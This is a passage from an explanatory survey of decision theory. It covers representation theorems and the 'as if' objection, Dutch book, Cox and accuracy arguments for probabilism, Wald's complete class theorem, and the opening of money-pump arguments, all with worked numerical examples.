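| Draw or loss | 3/4 | −2/3 | 5/8 | −4/5 |
| Win or loss | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both descriptions put the six propositions in the same order and obey the averaging rule. But a win is as likely as a loss on the first description and three times as likely on the second. To get from the first to the second, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + Des/4 and divide its desirability by the same number. The method works for any set of propositions if we set the desirability of a certain truth to 0 and the multiplier, 1 + c·Des for some constant c, is always positive.

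If there were no limit to how good or how bad propositions could be, the multiplier would be negative somewhere for every c except 0, so the probabilities would be unique. But the axioms do not require anyone to have such extreme desires.

The fan's preferences do not even determine which of two events she thinks is more likely. Steele and Stefánsson's *Notes to Decision Theory* (2020) cites a theorem that two probability functions are identical if they rank infinitely many propositions in the same order. So whenever preferences are consistent with two different functions, those functions rank some pair of propositions differently. Joyce's solution was to take the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely as a second starting point, alongside her preferences. This fixes the probabilities, but only by assuming some of the beliefs that Savage had hoped to derive.

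### The "as if" objection

Both theorems show that an agent chooses as if she had certain credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this does not tell us what she believes or wants. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't human.

They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy the axioms, the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants to endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before the blow. One might reply that no mind could work like this, but then the link between preference and belief would rest on that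 claim about minds rather than on the theorem.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda had made the related point in 2000 that rules other than expected utility can produce the same preferences. Suppose a person's degrees of belief are the squares of the first walker's credences, 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for no rain. They add up to 0.52, so they are not probabilities. But when he makes decisions, he weights the utilities by the square roots of his degrees of belief, 0.6 and 0.4, so he always chooses as the first walker does. Meacham and Weisberg give a stranger example, a function that violates every axiom of probability.

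The objection also applies to claims about how people ought to choose. Suppose Jones wants some old whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility by his own credences and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He still satisfies the axioms as long as all his preferences match those of some possible expected-utility agent, perhaps one who disapproves of drinking. To show that he is irrational, we would need the further premise that the credences and utilities in the representation are really his.

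### Replies

We could make this premise true by definition, taking "credence" and "utility" to mean whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg answer that we could then never use the theory to criticize anyone, because people who violate the axioms would have no credences or utilities, and everyone else would maximize expected utility automatically. Many people do violate the axioms. For example, they will drive across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

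David Christensen proposed making the link between belief and preference a requirement of rationality. If you think one event is more likely than another, you ought to prefer to stake a prize on the more likely one. This requirement makes Holmes irrational, but it does not rule out the man with squared credences, because squaring preserves the order of the probabilities and so he always bets on the more likely event.

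Zynda responded that the two walkers have the same beliefs, written in different numbers. On this view, only what all the descriptions share is real, such as the judgement that rain is likelier than no rain. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much, because we also want to say that one thing is *much* likelier than another. Zynda can partly answer this by taking "A is twice as likely as B" to mean that A is as likely as "B or C", where B and C are incompatible and equally likely. This uses only comparisons, though more of them than most people ever make. It does not help with comparisons between people, such as the claim that one walker is more confident of rain than the other.

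Bradley makes a more modest claim for the theorems. He grants that they will not persuade someone who rejects the Bayesian account of how belief and desire guide choice, but he thinks they are useful for showing people who already accept much of that account which simple principles it depends on.

The objection also matters less if the aim is only to predict choices, because the two descriptions of the walker differ about her credences but predict the same behaviour. Meacham and Weisberg reply that calling someone representable as an expected-utility agent only repeats that she satisfies the axioms. That is a fair complaint about using the theorem to justify expected utility, but a probability function and a utility function are still useful for prediction because they summarize a vast number of preferences.

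Even so, the predictor has to know how the agent understands her options. We may see the walker leave her umbrella at home without knowing whether she thinks it leaks. Bradley argues that observed choices alone cannot reveal preferences among acts in Savage's sense, because we cannot observe what outcome the agent expects in each state.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), Kenny Easwaran argues in the opposite direction. He starts with probabilities and utilities instead of deriving them from preferences, and uses dominance to justify choosing by expected value. This avoids having to show that an agent who can be represented as having certain probabilities and utilities actually has them, but it requires a separate argument that her credences should be probabilities.

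## Why credences should be probabilities: Dutch books, Cox's theorem and accuracy

Anyone who starts from credences, as Easwaran does, has to explain why they should obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, no credence is below 0, a logical truth has a credence of 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that either is true is the sum of their credences. Philosophers have defended these laws by appealing to betting losses, common-sense conditions on reasoning, and accuracy.

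### Dutch books

Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. She treats each credence as the fair price, in dollars, of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and will buy or sell at that price. Because her credences add up to more than 1, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.20, and she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both her credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1.

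A bookmaker may need three bets to exploit someone whose credences break the addition law. Suppose a man waiting for a parcel has a credence of 0.3 that it will come on Monday, 0.3 that it will come on Tuesday, and 0.5 that it will come on one of those days. The bookmaker sells him a Monday ticket and a Tuesday ticket for 30 cents each, and buys from him a ticket on either day for 50 cents. Each ticket pays a dollar if it wins. The man is now 10 cents down, and if one of his tickets wins, he owes the bookmaker the dollar it pays.

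The Dutch book theorem generalizes these examples. If an agent's prices violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that the converse follows easily from expected values. When the prices are probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite set of them. A set that guaranteed a loss would have a negative expected value.

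Without the converse, the theorem would give us no reason to obey the laws, since people who obeyed them might be just as exposed to certain losses. Even with the converse, the possibility of certain gains poses a puzzle. If the bookmaker had taken the other side of every bet, the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would have made a certain 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and by parallel reasoning it would favour breaking the laws. His solution is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. People with probabilistic credences can then make certain gains too, as when someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 buys both tickets at 40 cents each. But only people who break the laws can suffer certain losses.

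### What is wrong with a sure loss?

Many people will never meet such a bookmaker, and anyone who does can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore concludes that the problem with these credences cannot be that they will lead to losses.

On a more promising interpretation, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms finds in Ramsey, the bets reveal an existing inconsistency. The man waiting for the parcel values the "Monday or Tuesday" ticket at 50 cents and the pair of separate tickets at 60 cents, although both pay the same whatever happens. He is inconsistent even if nobody offers him a bet.

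This interpretation assumes that he values the pair at the sum of the separate prices. People often don't value bets like that. The encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both, because he could end up walking home. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about the addition law. If an agent cares about the net result of all its transactions, it is unclear why it should make all three. We can avoid this difficulty by considering only agents who value every extra dollar equally, as Christensen did in a later version of the argument. But then the fault may lie in combining these credences with those preferences, so the argument no longer shows that the credences would be faulty in every agent.

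The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 may also refuse to pay the prices the Dutch book requires. If she buys a rain ticket for 60 cents, she gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. If she weights each result by her credence in it, buying the ticket is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents to her, so she refuses. The most she will pay for either ticket is 50 cents, and at that price there is no Dutch book.

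The ticket's fair price is 60 cents only if we weight the loss by 0.4, which is not her credence in no rain. Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013 that the usual rule for valuing bets therefore assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. A defender could reply that if the agent first values the $1 prize at 60 cents and then subtracts the price, she breaks even. Her verdict on the ticket then depends on how she sets out the calculation, which is itself a kind of inconsistency.

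The law that logical truths have probability 1 is harder to defend this way. Someone who doubts a difficult theorem may not be valuing anything in two different ways, and her doubt may be reasonable given what she knows.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

A football fan has a credence of 0.5 that her team's striker will play, and 0.8 that the team will win if he does. By Bayes' rule, her credence in a win should become 0.8 if she learns he is playing, but she plans to make it 0.6. The philosopher David Lewis devised a set of bets against such plans. Before the team is announced, a bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair.

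| Ticket | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the striker plays and the team wins | 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 = $0.40 |
| 2 | $0.80 if the striker does not play | 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.40 |
| 3 | $0.20 if the striker plays | 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10 |

She has spent 90 cents. If the striker doesn't play, ticket 2 pays 80 cents and the others pay nothing, so she loses 10 cents. If he does play, ticket 3 pays 20 cents. Ticket 1 is now a bet on a win, and she sells it back to the bookmaker for 60 cents, her new fair price. She again receives 80 cents in total and loses 10. If she had planned a credence above 0.8, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet.

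The bookmaker must know her plan before selling the tickets. If she unexpectedly adopted a credence of 0.9, she would sell ticket 1 back for 90 cents and end up 20 cents ahead. As the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bets therefore work only against someone who has committed in advance to a particular departure from Bayes' rule. If she has a definite credence that she will keep to her plan, the bookmaker can sometimes cover himself with a side bet, but she may have no such plan or credence. Ian Hacking had noticed in 1967 that if someone departs from Bayes' rule without having planned to, no set of bets based on her new credences guarantees a loss, as long as they are still probabilities. So the argument gives her a reason not to plan a departure from Bayes' rule, but no reason to follow the rule if she has no plan.

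The argument also requires the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive. Suppose a coin is under one of three cups, and a woman has a credence of 1/3 in each. A friend who knows where it is will tell her either that it is not under the right-hand cup or that it is not under the left-hand cup. If she conditions on exactly what he tells her, her credence in the middle cup will rise to 1/2 either way. A bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on the middle cup from her for 33 cents and sell it back for 50 cents after he tells her.

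The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that because such losses are possible, Dutch book arguments for updating by Bayes' rule are invalid. In this example, however, she could condition on her friend having made the statement, instead of only on its content. If he chooses at random when the coin is under the middle cup, her credence in that cup stays at 1/3 and the loss disappears.

A bookmaker can also exploit people who have done nothing wrong by betting with them at different times. Christensen imagines a man who has just taken a drug that will convince him, an hour from now, that he can fly. He sensibly gives almost no credence now to being able to fly. A bookmaker could buy a $1 ticket on his flying from him for 1 cent now and sell it back to him for 99 cents in an hour. He will lose 98 cents, but it would be worse to avoid the loss by believing now that he can fly. A sure loss from bets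 placed at different times is therefore not enough to show that someone's present credences are irrational.

### Cox's theorem

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects more generally that Dutch book arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and that it is unclear whether preferences bear on what makes beliefs good. In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox proposed a defence of probability that does not mention bets or preferences.

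Cox assumes that an agent's degree of belief in one claim given another is a real number. Writing b(V | U) for the degree of belief in V given U, his two main conditions are:

- b(not V | U) = S(b(V | U)) for some function S.
- b(V and W | U) = F(b(W | V and U), b(V | U)) for some function F.

For example, your confidence that it will rain and the bus will be late must depend only on your confidence that it will rain and your confidence that the bus will be late if it rains. Ordinary probabilities meet the conditions with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox allows other functions but requires them to be twice differentiable. He concludes that we can rescale the agent's degrees of belief so that they obey the laws of probability.

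Cox's theorem shows only that credences can be rescaled into probabilities, which is a weaker conclusion than that of the Dutch book argument. Someone whose degrees of belief are the squares of probabilities satisfies Cox's conditions, since taking square roots turns them back into probabilities. Even credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could be 0.5 and 0.5 on another scale.

The crucial step in Cox's proof concerns the order in which we combine beliefs. Suppose you wonder whether it will rain, the bus will be late and you will miss your train. Let z be your degree of belief in rain, y in a late bus given rain, and x in a missed train given both. You could combine x with y first or y with z first, and either way you should reach the same degree of belief in all three:

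F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Mathematicians call this property associativity. Cox shows that if F is associative for all numbers and smooth enough, then F is multiplication once the numbers are suitably rescaled. But his conditions guarantee associativity only for numbers that occur as the agent's degrees of belief, and an agent who considers finitely many possibilities has only finitely many of these.

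In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed a case where this matters. He divided twelve possibilities into four groups of three and gave each possibility a weight. In the first group the weights are 3, 2 and 6. The degree of belief in the first possibility is 3/5 given that one of the first two is true. Given the whole group, the degree of belief that one of the first two is true is 5/11, and the degree of belief in the first is 3/11, so F(3/5, 5/11) must equal 3/11. The other groups work in the same way, except that Halpern lowered one number in the last group very slightly, by δ/19.

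| Relative weights in the group | What F must satisfy |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

If we combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 starting with the first two, the first and third rows give 3/19. If we start with the last two, the second and fourth rows give (3 − δ)/19. F is therefore not associative, and no rescaling turns these degrees of belief into probabilities. Yet they meet both of Cox's conditions, with S(x) = 1 − x and an infinitely differentiable F.

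Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding the assumption that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's degrees of belief about some chain of events come as close to those numbers as we like. This assumption requires infinitely many possibilities, and Terenin and Draper (2015) complain in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that it rules out even the roll of two dice.

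We could instead require F to be associative for all numbers. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern acknowledges overlooking that Cox had assumed this in 1946. With this assumption, the proof works for finitely many possibilities, although it also needs similar equations for S. The weakness of this repair is that it restricts how the agent would combine degrees of belief that it never has.

Other repairs enlarge the set of things the agent has beliefs about. Halpern shows that the theorem holds if we can add enough irrelevant events, such as fair coin tosses, to make Paris's assumption true of the enlarged set. It also holds if the same F and S apply to every subject the agent might think about, and the agent's credences across those subjects take enough different values. Terenin and Draper assume a continuity condition, and that the conditions still hold if we imagine the same situation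 happening twice. They say their version covers both dice and infinite sets.

The coin tosses seem a modest addition for someone who already has precise degrees of belief, and Halpern does not suggest giving up probability. He conjectures that beliefs meeting Cox's original conditions are always close to probabilities in some sense. The assumption that degrees of belief are real numbers is a greater difficulty, because it implies that of any two claims, the agent believes one more strongly or believes both equally. The repairs that Halpern discusses also exclude someone who only sorts claims into a few grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". Cox's theorem gives people who don't already think in precise numbers no reason to start.

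### Accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could be, whatever the facts are. One measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score. To calculate it, we count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between each credence and that number, and add up the results.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
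|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

We can see why by drawing a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. Perfect accuracy is the point (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. Credences that add up to 1 lie on the line between these points. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), which by Pythagoras' theorem is closer than (0.6, 0.6) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

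The general result applies to any score that is continuous and strictly proper. A continuous score never jumps when credences change slightly. A strictly proper one gives anyone with probabilistic credences a better expected score from their own credences than from any others. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.6. By your own lights, the expected Brier penalty for a credence of x in rain is 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is lowest when x is 0.6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), for every such score:

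- If your credences break the laws of probability, some probabilistic credences score better in every possible case.
- If they obey the laws, no alternative scores at least as well in every case and better in some.

The second part does the same work as the converse Dutch book theorem. It covers only alternatives that assign credences to the same claims.

Dominance depends on the choice of score. If we add up the distances instead of their squares, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both score 1 whether or not it rains, so neither dominates the other. This score is not strictly proper, because with a credence of 0.6 in rain, you would expect a penalty of 0.48 for keeping that credence and only 0.40 for becoming certain of rain.

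Joyce later defended strict propriety by arguing that any probabilistic credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence, so no reasonable measure of accuracy should lead someone who holds them to think that other credences are just as good. Hájek objects that this defence protects only probabilistic credences, so a person who doesn't already favour such credences may not accept it.

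Accuracy arguments also support Bayes' rule. The football fan's present credence in a win, given that the striker plays, is 0.8. Using that credence, she expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 if she responds to the striker playing by adopting 0.8, and 0.20 if she adopts 0.6. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, for strictly proper scores, planning to follow Bayes' rule gives the best expected accuracy when one of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence will come in. This shows the fault in her plan to adopt 0.6 without appealing to a bookmaker, but the result still concerns only plans.

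The accuracy argument does not need anyone to offer bets, but a credence can have merits besides accuracy. Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and whose credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. By the Brier score, credences of 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails are more accurate however the coin lands. But adopting them, or any other pair that beats hers in both cases, would mean giving heads a credence other than its known chance of 0.7, so she might reasonably refuse to switch. Still, a 0.7 chance of heads leaves only a 0.3 chance of tails, so she has a good reason to change her credence in tails to 0.3, even though her new credences would score worse than her old ones if the coin landed tails.

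It is also unclear how to compare the accuracy of people who have opinions about different things. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain and no opinion about "no rain" has a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.50 of someone with a credence of 0.5 in each. But having fewer opinions should not count as being more accurate. If we use the average instead of the total, the best strategy is to have a credence of 1 in a single logical truth and no other opinions. The accuracy argument works best when we hold the list of claims fixed.

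### Beliefs and preferences

None of these arguments establishes what an agent should want. Thornley makes this point about Dutch books and Cox's theorem, and it also applies to accuracy arguments, because accuracy depends only on credences and the facts. Dutch book arguments make assumptions about preferences when they turn credences into prices, but they do not show that an agent's preferences must be complete, transitive, independent or continuous.

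Someone who makes the Allais choices, for instance, can know the probability of every ticket and have probabilistic credences about the draw. But her preferences violate Independence, so she is not an expected-utility agent. The diner with cyclic preferences among pizzas may also have probabilistic credences about which slice he will get.

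## The complete class theorem: undominated decision rules and prior probabilities

Wald started with an agent who already has a number for how bad each result would be, whereas the arguments about credences start with degrees of belief. The agent must act on limited data, and Wald asked which ways of acting on the data are not dominated by any other.

### Wald's set-up

Suppose a car won't start, and a mechanic knows that either the battery or the alternator has failed. These are the two states. She can replace the battery first, replace the alternator first, or send the car to a specialist. She loses 1 hour if she starts with the right part and 5 hours if she starts with the wrong one. She loses 4 hours if she uses the specialist, whichever part has failed.

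Before she chooses, she checks a warning light that comes on in 80 per cent of cars with a failed alternator and 20 per cent of cars with a failed battery. A decision rule specifies an action for each observation, such as "replace the alternator if the light is on and the battery if it is off". If she follows this rule and the battery has failed, she loses 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 hours on average. The average is the same if the alternator has failed, so the rule's expected losses are (1.8, 1.8), with the battery first. These losses don't depend on how common either fault is.

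A rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no available rule dominates it. A set of rules is a complete class if every rule outside the set is dominated by one inside it, so nobody has a reason to look outside the set. A prior assigns probabilities to the states before any observation. According to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021), Wald showed that in many problems the rules that minimize expected loss for some prior form a complete class.

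### Three points on a graph

Say the warning light is broken, so that the only rules are the three actions.

| Rule | Hours lost if the battery has failed | Hours lost if the alternator has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery first | 1 | 5 |
| Alternator first | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist | 4 | 4 |

We can plot each rule as a point, with the first loss on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Points further down or to the left are better.

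Neither (1, 5) nor (5, 1) dominates (4, 4), because each is worse in one state. But the mechanic could toss a fair coin to decide which part to replace first, and she would then lose 3 hours on average whichever part has failed. This mixture, (3, 3), dominates the specialist. On the graph, the mixtures of the first two rules form the straight line between them, and (4, 4) lies above that line.

There is also no prior for which the specialist is the best choice. If the probability of a failed battery is p, the expected losses are:

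- Battery first: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p
- Alternator first: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p
- Specialist: 4

The specialist does at least as well as "battery first" only if p is 1/4 or less, and at least as well as "alternator first" only if p is 3/4 or more.

In *Complete Class*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2018) gives a similar example with gains instead of losses. An action worth 2 in each of two possible worlds has a better worst case than actions worth (1, 10) and (10, 1), but an even mixture of those two has an expected value of 5.5 in each world.

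The mechanic doesn't need to toss a coin to choose well. Given a prior, a mixture's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of the rules it combines, so at least one of those rules does at least as well. If she thinks the two faults are equally likely, she expects to lose 3 hours whichever part she starts with, and the same if she tosses the coin.

### From a line to a prior

The general argument uses two regions of the graph. One contains the points she can achieve, including all mixtures, and the other contains the points that would dominate the rule in question. Both regions are convex, meaning that the line segment joining any two points in a region stays inside it. If the rule is undominated, the regions do not overlap, and a theorem of geometry guarantees that a straight line separates them.

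For the mixture (3, 3), the line is x + y = 6. "Battery first" and "alternator first" lie on it, and the specialist lies above it, since 4 + 4 = 8. If we divide by 2, the line becomes

½x + ½y = 3.

The left-hand side is a rule's expected loss for someone who gives each fault a probability of 1/2. No achievable point lies below the line, so no available rule has a lower expected loss under that prior than a rule on the line.

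In general, the line has the form px + (1 − p)y = c, and its slope, −p/(1 − p), determines the prior. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more states it becomes a hyperplane.

Probabilities can't be negative, so we also have to show that the weights on x and y aren't negative. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) do this by extending the set of achievable points to include every point that is worse than one of them. The line still has to keep all these points on one side. If the weight on some state were negative, increasing the loss in that state enough would take a point across the line.

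When the warning light works, the best achievable points form two straight edges, from (1, 5) to (1.8, 1.8) and from there to (5, 1). Many lines touch this region only at the corner (1.8, 1.8), so following the light is optimal for many priors, namely those that put the probability of a failed battery between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the mechanic should replace the battery first whatever the light shows.

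She can get the same answer by updating. If her prior for a failed battery is 0.7 and the light comes on, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a failed battery to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, so she should start with the alternator. The decision rule with the lowest expected loss in advance always picks the best action after updating. The theorem therefore also supports planning to act on probabilities updated by Bayes' rule.

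### The exact statement

The line argument shows that every undominated rule is optimal for some prior. The converse is easier to prove, and it holds if the prior gives every state a positive probability. A rule that dominated the optimal one would have a lower loss in at least one state and a higher loss in none, so its expected loss would be lower, which is impossible.

This reasoning fails if the prior gives some state a probability of zero. Suppose the mechanic is certain that the battery has failed. She can buy a new one from a shop that accepts returns or from one that doesn't, with losses of (1, 5) and (1, 6). Both choices are optimal by her prior, but the first dominates the second.

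If there are finitely many states and finitely many unmixed rules, and the agent may mix them, we can always find a prior without zeros:

**A rule is undominated if and only if it is optimal for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.**

The achievable region then has straight edges and corners. If a horizontal or vertical line touches the region at an undominated point, we can tilt the line slightly around that point and still keep the whole region on one side.

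We can't always do this if the region is curved, as jessicata showed in a comment on Demski's post with an example about forecasting a coin toss. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q of heads, and her penalty is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. Announcing 0 is undominated, because every other forecast has a larger penalty if the coin lands tails. But a forecaster whose prior for heads is h minimizes her expected penalty by announcing h, so announcing 0 is optimal only if her prior for heads is exactly 0. On the graph, the curve of possible forecasts flattens out as it reaches the horizontal axis, and only a horizontal line touches it there without crossing it.

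Demski had claimed that a rule is undominated if and only if it is optimal for a prior without zeros. He accepted the correction. Thornley's later summary makes the same claim without saying that it requires finitely many rules. With finitely many states and a curved region, only two weaker statements hold in general:

- A rule that is optimal for a prior without zeros is undominated.
- An undominated rule is optimal for some prior, which may have zeros.

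*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) connects undominated rules to priors that may assign infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If the forecaster gives heads an infinitesimal probability, announcing 0 is better than announcing any ordinary positive number.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Wald worked with compact sets of states, such as all coin biases from 0.1 to 0.9 inclusive, and needed losses to be continuous in a strong sense. Polson and Zantedeschi note that even under standard conditions, an undominated rule may not be optimal for any prior, and may only be a limit of rules that are each optimal for some prior.

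### What the agent must already have

The agent must start with a list of states, and the list affects which rules are dominated. If the wiring might also be faulty, and in that state the mechanic would lose 1 hour by using the specialist and 5 by trying either repair herself, the losses become (1, 5, 5) and (5, 1, 5) for her two repairs and (4, 4, 1) for the specialist. Nothing now dominates using the specialist. Adding enough states in this way could make almost any rule undominated.

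She also needs to know how likely each observation is in each state. Since the theorem is supposed to explain why agents should use probabilities at all, Demski removes this assumption by including the observation in the state. The mechanic would then have four states, such as "failed battery, light on". This makes the theorem easier to apply but weakens its conclusion. One perverse rule is to replace the battery when the light is on and the alternator when it is off. With the original percentages, its losses are (4.2, 4.2) and following the light dominates it, but no rule dominates it when there are four states and no percentages. It is then optimal for someone who thinks that the light usually signals a failed battery.

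The theorem also requires a numerical loss for every action in every state, from which it derives a prior but not a utility function. The prior depends on how we scale the losses. If we double all the losses in the battery state, the mixture (3, 3) becomes (6, 3), and the prior that supports it changes from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3), but the same rules are still dominated. As with the walker and her umbrella, we can't tell whether an agent considers a state likely or cares a lot about what happens in it unless we can compare losses between states.

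Finally, the agent must be able to mix rules and must value a mixture at its average loss. Suppose the mechanic has promised to return the car within 4 hours. She might reasonably prefer a certain loss of 4 hours to a coin toss between 1 and 5, even though the toss averages 3. The theorem does not imply that this preference is irrational, because hours are then the wrong measure of loss. Her losses would have to be measured on a scale that reflects her attitude to gambles with known chances, as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do.

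Demski sketches an argument that assumes less. He starts with a ranking of the options in each state and uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to turn each ranking into utilities. He then treats the results of coin tosses as part of the state and argues that any violation of Independence would lead to a dominated choice. He also drops Continuity, which means allowing infinite utilities. But he still needs the rankings within each state to be complete and transitive.

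### What the prior tells us

Dominance can rule out methods that look sensible. Polson and Zantedeschi describe a forecaster whose probability of heads on the next coin toss is the share of heads so far. After three tails, she gives heads a probability of 0. Her penalty is infinite if an event she gave probability 0 occurs. Any coin that can land both ways might produce three tails and then a head, so her expected penalty is infinite for every such coin. If she instead added half a head and half a tail to her counts, she would give heads a probability of 0.5/4 = 0.125 after three tails, and her expected penalty would always be finite. This second method is optimal for a particular prior over the coin's bias, and it dominates the first.

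An undominated rule can still be foolish. The mechanic could replace the battery first in every car and ignore the light, even if nearly every car she has repaired had a failed alternator. This rule is optimal under a prior probability of 0.9 that the battery has failed, and the theorem does not rule out that prior as unreasonable.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* calls complete class theorems by far the best argument for Bayesian reasoning. But it objects that in many problems, a statistician's rule is undominated even if she always gives the same estimate, whatever the data, or starts with a prior so far from the truth that she might learn very slowly or never. It adds that statisticians who reject subjective priors can still use Bayesian methods because of their low expected losses, and can choose a prior for its practical results without claiming that it expresses anyone's beliefs.

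The theorem does not require agents to act on their beliefs. Suppose the light is broken and the mechanic is 90 per cent confident that the alternator has failed, but she replaces the battery first. Her expected loss is 4.6 hours, compared with 1.4 if she had started with the alternator. Yet her choice is undominated, because it is the best choice if the battery has failed. To criticize her, we have to assume that she should minimize expected loss by her own credences, which is the principle that a coherence argument was supposed to establish.

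Jessicata makes a related point about groups. Several people might settle a dispute by bargaining and reach a result that no alternative improves on for everyone. We can describe that result as maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, though they did not reach it by choosing weights and maximizing the sum. Similarly, we can find a prior that fits an agent's decision rule after the fact, even if the agent never used a prior.

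### Which theorem is central?

Some writers on AI, including the researcher John Wentworth, still consider this theorem a better foundation than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Wentworth argues that the latter is hardly a coherence theorem, because it assumes that the agent faces known probabilities. That assumption suits a casino, but in most environments the probabilities aren't given. Wald's theorem instead derives a prior from the requirement not to waste anything the agent values. Wentworth therefore expects selection for efficiency to produce agents that behave as though they had probabilities of their own. He thinks many objections to utility theory are really objections to von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions. However, he also thinks the best coherence theorem has yet to be discovered.

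Demski prefers Wald's theorem for another reason. Dutch books and money pumps concern losses in hypothetical bets and trades, whereas a dominated rule is a poor choice in the decision the agent actually faces. We can also show the mechanic her mistake by pointing out a rule that takes her less time on average whichever part has failed, rather than by taking her money.

One reply to Wentworth is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs only some known chances. We can then infer the agent's other probabilities from its choices between bets, as in Savage's theory. Wentworth answers that this method works only if we can separate the agent's beliefs from its way of choosing, and that a system may behave like an expected-utility agent without having separate parts for believing and choosing.

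His contrast between the theorems is also less sharp than it appears. Wald's argument against the specialist assumes a coin with a known chance of heads and an agent who values the toss at its average loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from given probabilities, while Wald derives probabilities from given utilities. Deriving both requires combining the two results or using something like Savage's theorem.

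Thornley objects that Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Suppose the mechanic cares about both her time and her customers' goodwill, and sometimes has no preference between saving an hour and keeping a customer happy, but isn't indifferent either. Then no single number represents her loss in each state, so we can't plot her rules on the graph or draw the line that gives her a prior. She can still avoid any rule that is worse for both her time and her customers. To apply Wald's theorem to her, we would first need a separate argument that her preferences should be complete, such as a money-pump argument.

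## Money pumps for transitivity and independence

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the fullest money-pump defence of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He holds that such an argument succeeds only if an otherwise rational agent who knows in advance what offers it faces still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

### Pumping a cycle

His opening example, which goes back to 1955, is about a job candidate and three contracts.

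| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. If she starts with A, she will, like the diner with his pizza slices, pay for each trade in a cycle. The dean charges her $20 each time to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

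She might avoid the money pump by never paying for an exchange. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up some small amount to get it.

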